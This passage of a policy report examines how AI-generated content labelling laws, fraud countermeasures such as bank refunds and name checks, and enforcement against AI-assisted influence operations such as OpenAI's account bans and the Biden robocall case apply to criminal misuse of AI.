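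| California AI Transparency Act | Images, audio and video | 2 August 2026 for large AI providers; 1 January 2027 for large platforms; 1 January 2028 for new cameras and recorders |
| China's labelling measures | Text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes | 1 September 2025 |

The European rule requires marks that software can read. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that the Council of the European Union adopted on 29 June 2026, gave existing systems four extra months to comply, according to Ropes & Gray. That period ended this week. Companies that don't comply risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Article 50 also requires anyone who publishes deepfakes, which are realistic fakes of people or events, to label them. The code of practice is a voluntary way to show compliance, and about 190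 organizations had signed it by the end of July, according to the European Commission.

California's law covers AI services with more than a million monthly users. They must put a hidden mark in their images, video and audio, let users add a visible one, and offer a free detection tool (Morgan Lewis, 2026). The California Legislature requires this tool to display data about the AI system, so it will not reveal who used it. Starting in 2027, the California Legislature's *California Assembly Bill 853* will require large sites to check for standard provenance data. The law also covers websites that offer AI models for download, according to National Law Review.

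China's measures require visible labels on content that might mislead people and hidden labels in the file's metadata. They come closer than the other two laws to identifying who used a system. A user may ask for content without a visible label, but the provider must then record who received it and keep that record for at least six months.

Laws that require AI output to be marked bind honest users most, because honest users generally leave the marks in place. An advertising agency that makes an image with ChatGPT has little reason to remove its provenance record and may be legally required to label the image. A fraudster can reword a text, strip a file's metadata or use an open-weight model with no watermark. The fraudster may not have to do any of this, since the European code exempts very short texts from watermarking. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, reports a threshold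 of 200 tokens, or about 150 words, and most scam text messages are shorter than that.

Under the code, signatories may not sell or promote tools for removing marks, and their terms of use must prohibit tampering with provenance records. But the code states that signatories cannot guarantee others will comply. A fraudster also does not need a system that marks its output, whereas ransomware gangs could not easily operate without exchanges.

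Marks can still help catch careless criminals, and they help websites label the large amount of AI content that people publish without meaning to deceive anyone. But if people come to expect a label on AI images, they may be more inclined to believe a fake that has none.

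## How well do the lessons fit AI-enabled fraud?

AI-enabled fraud resembles ransomware more than most other AI misuse does, because the criminal wants money and investigators can often trace it. But fraudsters reach far more people than ransomware gangs do, and their victims can't recover the money they sent the way a ransomware victim can restore data from a backup.

### What AI adds

Voice-cloning software copies a person's voice from a short recording and uses it to speak whatever the fraudster types or says. Similar software can put one person's face over another's during a video call. Language models write fluent messages in any major language, so clumsy wording no longer gives a foreign fraudster away. The models can also keep up conversations with many targets at once.

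The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which draws on complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, describes how criminals use AI. Some imitate the voice of a relative who seems to be in trouble and phone the family. Romance fraudsters use AI to write profiles and scripts. Investment fraudsters use it to generate thousands of conversations that look different, and they advertise with fake videos of celebrities. Some job applicants disguise their voices in online interviews, where a cough that doesn't match the speaker's lips can expose them.

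AI may matter most because it makes each attempt cheaper. A fraudster's expected profit follows the same formula as a ransomware attacker's, except that deceiving the victim and getting paid are usually a single step. In an invented example, one target in 2,000 sends $3,000, so the average income per target is $1.50. If a person conducts each conversation and it costs $2, the fraud loses money. If software does it for 20 cents, the profit is $1.30 per target, before accounting for the risk of punishment. Banks would then have to block about 87% of the payments to make the fraud unprofitable, compared with the 40% cut in payments that was enough in the earlier ransomware example.

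### The Arup case

The best-known fraud of this kind cost Arup, a British engineering firm, about $25.6 million. In mid-January 2024, a finance employee in its Hong Kong office received a message that appeared to come from the chief financial officer in the UK. According to the South China Morning Post, the message said the company had to carry out a secret transaction.

Fortune (2024) reported that the employee was suspicious at first but put his doubts aside after a video call with the chief financial officer and other colleagues. Everyone else on the call was fake. Police superintendent Baron Chan said the fraudsters had imitated the real people using video and audio found on YouTube, according to Hong Kong Free Press (2024). Over about a week, the employee made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million to five bank accounts. The police received a report on 29 January and had made no arrests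 when the case became public a week later.

Arup's chief information officer, Rob Greig, said in the World Economic Forum's *This engineering firm was hit by a deepfake fraud* that the criminals had not compromised any of the company's systems. Multi-factor login and monitoring software would therefore have done little to stop them. A phone call to the chief financial officer on a number the company already had would probably have exposed the fraud before the first transfer.

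### How much do people lose?

Fraud losses are growing, but nobody has a good measure of AI's share. Victims reported $20.9 billion in losses to the FBI in 2025, 26% more than in 2024, and $17.7 billion of that came from fraud. The 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI accounted for $893 million, or about 4% of all losses. Most of this, $632 million, came from investment fraud.

The true share is probably higher, because many victims never learn that AI was involved. A well-written email looks the same whether a person or a model wrote it. The figure may also include some fraud committed without AI, because the FBI counts complaints that contain "AI-related information". A complaint about a fake AI trading program sold by an ordinary swindler could therefore be counted. The FBI first recorded this category in 2025, so the data cannot yet show a trend.

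One large case can also distort the totals. American businesses reported losing $30 million in 2025 to AI-assisted *business email compromise*, in which a criminal poses as an executive or supplier to obtain a payment. A single loss the size of Arup's would equal 85% of that total.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, counted about $16 billion in reported fraud losses for 2025, roughly 25% more than in 2024. Adding this to the FBI's figure could count some losses twice, because the FTC's database includes reports from other government agencies. An FTC official quoted in The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says* said reported losses were only a fraction of the real ones.

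Criminals stole £1.28 billion through payment fraud in the UK in 2025, according to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the banks' trade association. The part most relevant to AI is authorised push payment fraud, in which a criminal tricks the victim into making a bank transfer. Losses from it rose 19% to £576.4 million.

The UK figures show no sign of a wave of frauds like the one against Arup. Cases in which a criminal posed as a company's boss fell from 277 in 2024 to 197 in 2025, and losses halved to £5.6 million. But losses to investment scams rose by 40% to £221.5 million. AI may be doing more damage through advertisements and long text conversations than through fake executives on video calls, which get more attention.

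### The conduct is already a crime

Under the American wire fraud statute, deceiving someone electronically to get their money carries up to 20 years in prison. In England and Wales, the Fraud Act 2006 sets a maximum of ten years for fraud by false representation. Neither law depends on how the criminal produced the lie, and the fraud against Arup would have been the same crime if the criminals had hired actors.

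In the frauds described here, someone set out to take the money, so Krook's problem of an AI agent that commits a crime while pursuing a lawful goal does not arise.

Regulators have added narrower rules. The FTC's Impersonation Rule, in effect since April 2024, bans posing as a business or a government body. Quartz (2026) reported that the agency brought 12 actions under the rule in about two years and recovered more than $70 million. Consumers reported to the FTC that they lost $2.95 billion to impostors in 2024 alone. In fiscal year 2025 the agency brought 40 fraud actions of all kinds, according to Orrick's *FTC testifies before Congress on fraud prevention and consumer protection* (2026), while consumers filed 3 million fraud reports in 2025. One action can stop a scheme with thousands of victims, but most fraudsters have little to fear from the agency.

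### How fraud differs from ransomware

The number of victims is the most obvious difference. The FBI received 452,868 complaints about online fraud in 2025, compared with 3,611 about ransomware. Individual losses are often small. The average British purchase scam, in which the victim pays for goods that never arrive, cost £671. But fraud is not always the smaller crime for its victim. American investment fraud averaged about $118,000 per complaint, while the median ransom in 2025 was almost $60,000. (An average is usually higher than a median, so the real gap is narrower.)

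Police cannot investigate hundreds of thousands of frauds one by one, so they have to look for accounts, phone numbers and wallets that many cases share. Under-reporting makes this harder, as it does with ransomware. In a January 2025 survey cited in Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), only half of British victims of authorised payment fraud had asked for their money back.

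Fraud victims also send money through more channels than ransomware victims do. Cryptocurrency featured in more than half of the losses reported to the FBI, but bank payments rank first in the FTC's figures. Bank transfers are easier to stop than bitcoin, since a bank can freeze the receiving account without a private key. In 2025 the FBI asked banks to freeze money in 3,900 cases involving $1.16 billion, and they froze $679 million, or 58%. That share is impressive, but these cases made up less than 1% of the fraud complaints.

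A freeze can also protect the next victim. In March 2025 a home buyer in Missouri wired $1.3 million to an account used in a fraud, and the FBI had it frozen. A month later a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account. The receiving bank recognized the account and alerted the sender, which recalled the money. The account's owner was also a victim, deceived into passing the money on, so tracing a payment to a named person would not have identified the criminal.

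Police can sometimes save victims of long-running frauds from further losses by finding them in time. The FBI's Operation Level Up contacted 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud in 2025, and 78% did not know they were being defrauded. The FBI estimates that the operation saved victims $226 million. As with CISA's ransomware warnings, the estimate depends on what victims would otherwise have paid, which nobody can observe.

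### Scam compounds and the Prince Group

Like ransomware gangs, many fraudsters work abroad, though not always in safe havens. India is a common base for call centres that pose as technical support or government offices, and its police have made more than 475 arrests in joint operations with the FBI since 2022. Investment fraud is harder to police. The FBI attributes it largely to organized groups in Southeast Asia that use trafficked people as forced labour.

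These groups operate from guarded compounds, mostly in Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar. Recruiters offer people well-paid office jobs, then confiscate their passports when they arrive and force them to defraud strangers. In 2023 the UN human rights office estimated that criminals were holding at least 120,000 people in Myanmar and about 100,000 in Cambodia this way.

Deterrence usually assumes that offenders weigh their expected profit against a prison sentence, but a worker who may be beaten for refusing to send messages does not. Tracing a message to the person who typed it may lead police to another victim. Punishment can deter only the people who own, manage or protect the compounds. AI could reduce the owners' need for forced workers, but it would also let them reach more targets while leaving fewer people who might escape and testify.

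The largest case against such an owner became public in October 2025. American prosecutors charged Chen Zhi, chairman of the Cambodian conglomerate Prince Group, with conspiracy to commit wire fraud and money laundering. They alleged that the group ran at least ten compounds, and that two sites held 1,250 phones controlling 76,000 social media accounts. The United States and the United Kingdom imposed sanctions on the group and its associates. The company denied wrongdoing.

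Prosecutors also asked a court to order the forfeiture of 127,271 bitcoins, then worth about $15 billion, which the government already held. It was the largest forfeiture action in the Justice Department's history. As in the Colonial Pipeline case, officials did not explain how they had obtained the private keys. Companies that trace cryptocurrency linked the coins to a mining business called LuBian, which appeared to have lost almost the same number to theft in 2020. A Chinese government agency accused the United States of carrying out that theft but offered no proof that outsiders could check.

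The case shows that investigators can trace fraud proceeds on a very large scale. The sum overstates what victims lost, though, because bitcoin's price had risen several-fold since 2020. Cambodia arrested Chen in January 2026 and sent him to China, which has no extradition treaty with the United States. It is too early to say whether the seizure reduced fraud. Americans reported losing $7.2 billion to cryptocurrency investment fraud in 2025, a quarter more than in 2024, but the charges came late in 2025.

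Meanwhile, the businesses that launder the money have grown. Bloomberg Law's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026) reports Chainalysis's estimate that criminals laundered more than $82 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025. Chinese-language networks handled $16.1 billion of it through nearly 1,800 active wallets, up from a handful a few years earlier. These networks also adapt quickly. When Telegram closed Huione Guarantee, a large marketplace for launderers, in May 2025, many sellers moved to a rival called Tudou. Criminals scattered in much the same way after the FBI seized the ransomware forum RAMP.

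### Checking the caller and the payee

The simplest defence against a cloned voice is to hang up and call back on a number obtained earlier. This works however good the imitation is, because it does not rely on recognizing the voice. Asking a question that only the real person could answer can also work. In 2024 a Ferrari executive became suspicious of a caller who sounded like the chief executive. The executive asked which book the chief executive had recently recommended, and the caller hung up. Most of the evidence for these checks is anecdotal, and the checks fail if employees feel unable to question an urgent order from a superior.

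*Name checks* compare the name a customer types with the name on the receiving account. Large British banks introduced them in 2020. The figures below, calculated from UK Finance's data, separate frauds that a name check might catch from those it probably won't.

| Type of authorised payment fraud | Losses in 2020 | Losses in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The victim meant to pay someone else, such as a solicitor or a supplier | £220 million | £139 million |
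| The victim paid the intended person, who was a fraudster | £201 million | £437 million |

Losses fell for the types of fraud that name checks should help prevent, but more than doubled for other types. Banks also introduced warnings and better monitoring in this period, so the fall cannot all be due to name checks. Some fraudsters probably switched to methods that the checks don't catch, such as fake investments, where a victim who believes the story will approve a payment to exactly the name the fraudster gave.

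A delay gives victims time to reconsider and banks time to investigate. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a suspicious payment for up to four business days. Nobody has published a separate estimate of how much fraud this prevents. Under an older scheme, bank staff call the police when a customer at the counter seems to be acting on a fraudster's instructions. UK Finance credits that scheme with preventing £58.8 million in losses in 2025, but it cannot help the many customers who pay by phone.

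Phone companies can check calls in a similar way. Large American phone companies have had to use a system called STIR/SHAKEN since 2021. The company where a call starts attaches a digital signature indicating whether it knows the customer and whether the customer has a right to use the number shown. The company that delivers the call verifies the signature and can warn the recipient or block the call. But the system doesn't check the caller's voice or honesty, so a fraudster who rents a number legitimately can get a signature that confirms both the customer and the number. Older parts of the phone network also lose signatures.

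*Traceback* starts from a completed call. The phone company that delivered the call identifies the company that passed it on, which identifies the one before, until investigators reach the customer who placed the call or the company that brought it into the country. Regulators can then cut off that source even if they cannot arrest anyone. In July 2022 the Federal Communications Commission, the US phone regulator, ordered phone companies to stop carrying calls from a group that had placed billions of calls about car warranties. By December such calls had dropped by 99%, according to a call-blocking company's figures, which the regulator cited.

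That operation was easy to recognize because it used enormous volumes of nearly identical recordings. A criminal who places a few calls in a cloned voice is harder to spot. Caller authentication has not stopped impersonation in general, either. Criminals who pose as government officials often work by phone, and losses to them nearly doubled to $798 million in 2025, according to the FBI.

### Making banks repay victims

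Since 7 October 2024, British banks and payment firms have had to refund most victims of authorised payment fraud. The customer's bank must normally pay within five business days, up to £85,000 per claim, and recovers half from the bank that received the money. It may deduct up to £100 and may refuse a customer who was grossly careless, unless that customer is vulnerable. The duty does not cover international transfers or payments to cryptocurrency exchanges. In June 2026 the UK was still the only country to require such refunds, according to the Reuters journalist Phoebe Seers.

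A refund takes nothing from the criminal, so it can reduce fraud only by giving banks a reason to block payments and close criminals' accounts. Receiving banks had the most to change, because they had previously paid almost nothing when a fraudster used one of their accounts.

The regulator commissioned the consultancy Frontier Economics to evaluate the first year. Frontier found that losses on domestic transfers were about 21% lower than in 2023, a reduction of £73 million a year. UK Finance's figures seem to contradict this.

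| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic transfers, by date of payment (Frontier Economics) | 2023 average | About 21% lower |
| Share of those losses refunded (Frontier Economics) | 54% | 65% |
| All authorised payment fraud, by date the case closed (UK Finance) | £460 million in 2023 | £576 million in 2025 |
| The same, without investment scams (UK Finance) | £352 million in 2023 | £355 million in 2025 |
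| International transfers from personal accounts (Frontier Economics) | £21 million in 2023 | £60 million in 2025 |

Much of the disagreement is about timing. Victims of investment scams can take 18 months to report them, so many cases that closed in 2025 began before the refund rule. Without investment scams, UK Finance's total stays flat instead of rising, but it still doesn't fall by a fifth. Growth in international fraud, which the rule doesn't cover, may hide some improvement within the UK.

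Frontier Economics had no comparison group, because the rule applied to every firm at once. Its best evidence that the rule caused the fall is that the firms with the worst records improved most. The five that had received the most fraud relative to their size cut their rates by 52% to 94%. This is consistent with the change in incentives, but firms with unusually bad figures in one period tend to have better figures in the next anyway.

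Displacement to international fraud could cancel much of the gain. Firms spend an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention and administration, leaving a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. If the rule caused the entire rise in international fraud and also prevented frauds that victims have yet to report, the result would be between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million. Frontier Economics considers a gain more likely because AI and the growth of online payments would probably have increased fraud without the rule.

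Victims within the scheme are better protected. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that they got back 88% of their losses in the first 18 months. But on UK Finance's broader measure, which includes businesses and international transfers, victims recovered about 61% in 2025, roughly the same as in 2023.

There is little sign so far that people take less care when they expect a refund, which is the main objection to compulsory refunds. Firms rejected only 3% of claims because the customer had been careless, and the proportion has not risen. But firms told Frontier Economics that the exception for carelessness is hard to use, so a low rejection rate doesn't prove that customers are careful. A regulator's survey described in FF News' *International Fraud Awareness Week* found that refunded victims felt more vigilant afterwards, though people who have just been defrauded are not typical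 consumers. The most convincing explanation is that only 24% of consumers had heard of the rule in January 2025. People cannot become careless because of a protection they don't know about, so carelessness may increase as awareness spreads.

### Sharing the cost more widely

Other governments have tied payment more closely to fault.

| Place | Who may have to pay | When |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Both banks | In most domestic cases, regardless of fault |
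| Singapore | The bank, or otherwise the phone company | If it failed a listed duty and a phishing message led to an unauthorised payment |
| Australia | Banks, phone companies and online platforms | If they failed to take reasonable steps against scams |
| European Union | The bank, and in some cases an online platform | If a criminal posed as the customer's bank, under rules agreed in November 2025 |

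Singapore's scheme, which began in December 2024, does not cover people who knowingly approve a payment, such as victims of a fake investment or an AI imitation of a relative. Singapore's police reported fraud losses of S$456 million in the first half of 2025, about 13% less than a year earlier, but the scheme covers too few kinds of fraud to explain much of the decline.

Australia passed its law in February 2025, with maximum fines above A$50 million. Reported losses had already fallen from A$3.1 billion in 2022 to A$2.0 billion in 2024. The government had opened a national anti-scam centre in 2023, and banks and phone companies had begun blocking more payments and messages. The fall suggests that cooperation can reduce losses before a legal duty takes effect, although companies may have acted partly because they expected the law.

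The EU has also required banks in the euro area to check payees' names since October 2025. Judging by the British figures, these checks will probably help with redirected payments but do little about fake investments.

British banks argue that platforms should share the cost of fraud. According to UK Finance, 66% of authorised payment frauds in 2025 started online and 17% by phone or text message. The banks have an obvious interest in this argument. The online cases also accounted for only 32% of the money lost, because many were small purchase scams. The consumer group Which? also blames technology companies, particularly Meta, for letting fraudsters use their services. The Payment Systems Regulator plans to publish data at the end of this year on which platforms fraudsters use.

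Platforms can act earlier than banks, before a victim has started to trust the fraudster. In one trial, UK Finance shared banks' intelligence with a large platform, which then detected 30% more fraudulent advertisements. UK Finance did not publish the number of advertisements or the losses prevented, so the trial's value to victims is unknown.

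## How well do the lessons fit AI-enabled manipulation campaigns?

Unlike fraudsters, the people behind a manipulation campaign may want only votes or sympathy. Researchers call these campaigns *influence operations*, meaning coordinated efforts to sway an audience while hiding who is behind them.

### How an influence operation works

A sponsor, often a government or a political campaign, decides what it wants an audience to believe and may hire a contractor. The contractor invents personas, which are fake people or organizations with names, photographs and histories. It publishes material under their names on social media or persuades a genuine news outlet to run it. Real people who believe the material may spread it for free. The contractor then reports its results to the sponsor, who decides whether to keep paying.

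AI makes most of this work cheaper, as it does for fraud. A language model can write fluently in the audience's language and keep hundreds of personas consistent. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that also asked ChatGPT for code to log in to several social media platforms automatically. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) studied a propaganda site with ties to Russia before and after it started using AI. Afterwards, the site published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and readers in a survey experiment found them about as persuasive as the older ones.

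Later operations may need even fewer people. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; later published in *Science*) describes groups of AI agents that keep the same identities over time, coordinate with one another and adapt to people's reactions with little supervision. One operator could run thousands of personas, try many versions of a message and repeat whichever worked best.

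Such swarms would be hard to detect. Platforms often find fake accounts by looking for groups that behave too much alike to be independent, such as 50 accounts that post the same sentence within a minute. A swarm could give each account its own wording and schedule. But much of this is still a forecast. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) concludes that the components are emerging, but that nobody has yet shown fully autonomous swarms to be in wide use.

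### Does AI change people's minds?

AI can persuade people who agree to talk with it. Before the 2024 American election, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had 2,306 people chat with a model that argued for one of the two main candidates. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025) reports that the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, the models moved opposing voters by about 10 points.

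*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, tested 19 models on almost 77,000 people in the United Kingdom. The most persuasive set-up moved opinions by about 16 points. Conversations were roughly 40% to 50% more persuasive than written messages, and more than a third of the effect remained a month later. Training a model to persuade mattered more than tailoring its arguments to the individual, so an operator may not need much personal data. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

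Both studies used models that are now more than a year old, and current ones may persuade better. But the participants had agreed to talk, while a fake persona on social media has to get people's attention first. If a campaign's posts reach a million people, one in 1,000 of them starts talking to a persona, and 2% of those conversations change a vote, the campaign gains 20 votes. If one person in 20 talked to a persona, the campaign would gain 1,000 votes, enough to decide a close local election.

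Many real campaigns have struggled to find an audience. Schroeder and colleagues cite research on the Russian operation on Twitter during the 2016 American election, which found that 1% of users saw 70% of the content and found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. OpenAI rates operations on the six-level Breakout Scale, which measures how far their material spreads. It put one recent operation in Category One because its activity stayed on a single platform, and another at the low end of Category Two because few real people seemed to share its posts. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but considers their effect on public opinion an open question.

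### OpenAI's October 2026 bans

On 8 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts behind two operations with a wider reach, a Russian one it named Dark Clark and an Iranian one it named Bogus Bylines (*Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*). It rated Dark Clark 5 and Bogus Bylines 4 on the six-level scale, according to *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* (Johnson, 2026).

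The Russian operators apparently controlled the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America. Its supposed leader, Mia Clark, did not exist, but it had real employees in Latin America who seem not to have known that they were working for Russians. These employees produced much of the centre's published research themselves, as Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*.

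The operators mainly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region. They used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. In one fake recording, the Ukrainian consul in Ecuador seemed to insult Ecuadorians. In another, which appeared during protests in Bolivia in May, a supposed employee of the state water company said the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The Bolivian government denied it.

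The Iranian operators invented at least seven journalists and pitched articles about the war between the United States and Iran. About a dozen small and medium-sized outlets, one with nearly 2 million Facebook followers, published or republished almost 100 of these articles between July 2025 and October 2026. The operators also produced batches of social media comments in English and Persian, which drew few likes or replies.

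In both cases OpenAI identified accounts and a likely country, but it did not name a person or government agency. The Russian accounts appeared to be based in Russia, where OpenAI does not offer its services, and used virtual private networks (VPNs) to hide their location. OpenAI saw possible links to Politology, reportedly a successor to the influence business of the late Wagner Group leader Yevgeny Prigozhin. Part of the evidence is that the operators asked ChatGPT about Politology far more than about any other Russian organization, but this is only a lead, because people also look up their competitors. The Iranian activity resembled the work of a commercial contractor, but OpenAI did not say who the contractor or its client might be.

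The ratings also need caution because they measure how far a story travelled, not how many people believed it, and a government may deny a rumour during a crisis even if few people have heard it. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that the Russian accounts used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors, who would presumably have welcomed evidence of success. OpenAI checked the claims itself and found that stories placed in established media had reached more people than fake social media accounts.

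Losing ChatGPT probably did not cripple either operation. OpenAI observed that both closely resembled complex operations from before generative AI, though AI made some of the work easier. The ChatGPT accounts may have been more useful to investigators than to the operators, since they contained discussions of wages, hiring and firing. Police got a similar inside view of ransomware gangs by seizing their servers.

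### Operations that survive exposure

Doppelganger, a Russian operation that copies the websites of news outlets such as Der Spiegel and The Guardian, has continued despite years of publicity. The research group EU DisinfoLab exposed it in September 2022. The European Union sanctioned two Russian companies behind it, Social Design Agency and Structura, in July 2023, and the United States did the same in March 2024. That September, the US Justice Department seized 32 of the operation's web addresses. Researchers still found hundreds of posts in its usual style on X before Germany's election in February 2025.

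A new web address costs a few dollars, so seizures do little lasting damage to an operation that treats its addresses as disposable. Exposure may even have helped the contractor, Social Design Agency. Internal documents leaked in 2024 showed that it collected Western reports about its work and presented them as proof of success. A contractor whose only important customer is the Russian government may gain from looking dangerous, whereas a ransomware developer loses affiliates when police embarrass him.

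Bans also matter less to operators who use several companies' models. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes the return of a Russian operation that the company had exposed a year earlier. The operation now seemed to be the work of a marketing company, and its operators were also trying to make videos with other companies' AI tools. In February 2026, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had refused to help someone associated with Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations*, 2026). OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that a Chinese influence operator had used more than one company's model.

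Exposure should do more harm to operations that depend on a reputation. The Social Research Center's employees can resign now that they know who was paying them, and editors can stop taking articles from the invented journalists. In August 2026 OpenAI banned Russian accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described expert community based in Israel (*Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia*). The institute's website listed at least three current or former experts of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. The Council's *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* reports that none of them had heard of the institute. Once such experts publicly deny any connection, the operators have to find other names to use.

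### Where the comparison with ransomware weakens

Ransomware victims know they have been attacked, though perhaps only one in five tells the police. A person who believes a false story about Ukraine has no reason to report it, so investigators learn about influence operations mainly from platforms, AI companies, researchers and leaks.

Money is less useful as evidence too, because the operator is paid by the sponsor, possibly entirely within Russia or Iran. But some payments do cross borders. In September 2024 American prosecutors alleged that employees of RT, the Russian state broadcaster, had secretly sent almost $10 million to a Tennessee company that published videos by American commentators. The payments came from foreign shell companies and left investigators a trail much like that of a ransom payment. The Doppelganger seizures also relied partly on payments. Prosecutors argued that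 the operators had used money from abroad to buy American web addresses in support of people under sanctions, and that their copies of news sites infringed trademarks.

The largest difference from ransomware is that much of the speech in manipulation campaigns is lawful. Encrypting a hospital's files is a crime whoever does it, so attribution only establishes whom to punish. But an American may generally publish an article attacking Ukraine's government, even an inaccurate one. If a foreign government directs someone in the United States to publish the same article, and that person deliberately fails to register as its agent, publishing it may be part of a crime with a maximum sentence of five years. Britain's foreign interference offence carries up to 14 years, but prosecutors must prove a connection to a foreign power. In such cases, investigators must identify the sponsor before they can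 tell whether there was an offence.

Sponsors also differ in how easily the law can reach them. A Russian agency that runs its own operation has a more secure haven than any ransomware gang. Other sponsors hire companies that operate openly. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reports that leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese technology company, seem to show it using generative AI to build influence operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong. Schroeder and colleagues add that domestic politicians are among the most prolific sources of misleading information. Such a politician has no foreign sponsor for investigators to find, and may be able to vote on any new law.

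For many operations, public exposure is therefore the main penalty available.

### The New Hampshire robocall

Investigators do sometimes identify a manipulator whom the courts can reach. On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, voters received phone calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice told them to "save" their votes for November. The caller ID showed the number of a local Democrat who was campaigning for Biden.

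The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) describes how Steve Kramer, a political consultant, arranged the calls. He wrote the script, had his father pay a street magician $150 for the recording, and hired Voice Broadcasting, which placed 9,581 calls. He told the magician that nobody could trace the calls because he had disguised the number.

Call traceback proved him wrong. It led investigators to Lingo Telecom, where a number of the calls had entered the phone network, and Lingo pointed them to Life Corporation. Life's response to a subpoena on 7 February identified Voice Broadcasting and its client, Kramer. The magician went public more than two weeks later, and Kramer then admitted responsibility.

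| Proceeding | Outcome | Did anyone pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Federal fine against Kramer | $6 million | Kramer refused |
| Federal settlement with Lingo | $1 million and stricter customer checks | Lingo agreed to pay |
| Criminal trial of Kramer | Not guilty on all 22 counts, June 2025 | No penalty |
| Civil suit by the League of Women Voters and three voters | $22,500 in damages and a nationwide ban on similar conduct | Kramer said he would not pay |

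The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) set Kramer's fine at $1,000 for each of 3,000 calls that it had verified, then doubled the total because the conduct was so serious. The FCC fined him for the false caller ID, not for the imitation of Biden or the lie about voting, though both helped to prove that he meant to deceive people.

NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025) reported that Kramer faced 11 counts of voter suppression and 11 of impersonating a candidate in his criminal trial. He admitted making the calls but testified that he had wanted to warn people about AI. He also argued that the voter suppression law did not apply because the primary was a meaningless straw poll. The Democratic National Committee had moved New Hampshire from its usual place in the calendar, and Biden was not on the ballot. The jury acquitted Kramer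 despite his confession and a complete trail of evidence. Juries don't explain their verdicts, so it is unclear which argument persuaded them.

In September 2026, a jury in a different kind of deepfake case also acquitted a motorcycle stunt performer of two felony counts of fraudulent use of deepfakes, as Bob Martin reported in *Jury finds internet personality not guilty on felony deepfake charges*. Two acquittals are too few to show that juries dislike such charges.

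Kramer told the Associated Press in late 2025 that he would not pay the civil damages either (*Political consultant defies court order in lawsuit over AI robocalls*). He had never appeared in that case, so the judge ruled against him by default. The League of Women Voters said the judgment found violations of the Voting Rights Act, a federal telephone law and two state laws. The ban on further calls may be more useful than the damages, because a court can punish him for disobeying it.

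Kramer may never have to pay the federal fine. In June 2026 the Supreme Court confirmed that an FCC fine becomes binding only if the Justice Department sues and wins a jury trial, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026). The department has until September 2029, five years after the order, to sue Kramer, and it has apparently not done so. Such a suit can succeed, as the department won a $9.9 million judgment against another robocaller. When the FCC fined Kramer, its chair promised such callers that "we will find you, and you will pay" (Bloomberg Law's *FCC Levies $6 Million Fine Against Biden Robocaller* (2024)), but Kramer has not yet paid.

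Lingo had much more to lose by resisting. The FCC had warned that if Lingo did not stop the illegal calls within 48 hours, other phone companies could refuse all of its traffic.

### Who identifies the operators now?

The US government has closed or shrunk most of the units that investigated foreign influence. In February 2025 the attorney general disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force. In April the State Department closed the successor to its Global Engagement Center, which exposed foreign propaganda. In August the director of national intelligence said she would dissolve the Foreign Malign Influence Center, which coordinated intelligence on the subject, and move its essential work elsewhere.

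Those who wanted the units closed argue that officials used the fight against foreign propaganda to restrict what Americans could say. The Constitution protects most political speech, including much that is false, and Americans have a right to receive foreign propaganda. Officials in several agencies asked platforms to look at particular posts or subjects, and a platform may find it hard to refuse a government that regulates it. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that the plaintiffs in the main lawsuit over these requests lacked standing, so it did not decide whether the officials had violated the Constitution.

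Suspicion of foreign influence can also be wrong. Before the 2020 election, the FBI warned platforms to expect foreign leaks of hacked material. When the New York Post published emails from a laptop belonging to Joe Biden's son Hunter, Twitter blocked links to the story and Facebook limited its spread. The laptop was genuine, but more than 50 former intelligence officials said the story looked like a Russian operation, while admitting they had no evidence.

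Defenders of the units reply that telling the public who is behind a campaign adds information without removing any. Intelligence agencies can intercept messages and recruit informants, so they can sometimes name the agency or official in charge of a campaign, which OpenAI could not do for either of its October cases. The objection about pressure on platforms is a good reason to forbid officials from asking them to remove lawful posts, but a weaker reason to stop officials from publishing evidence about foreign governments. The laptop case shows why officials should publish the evidence along with the accusation.

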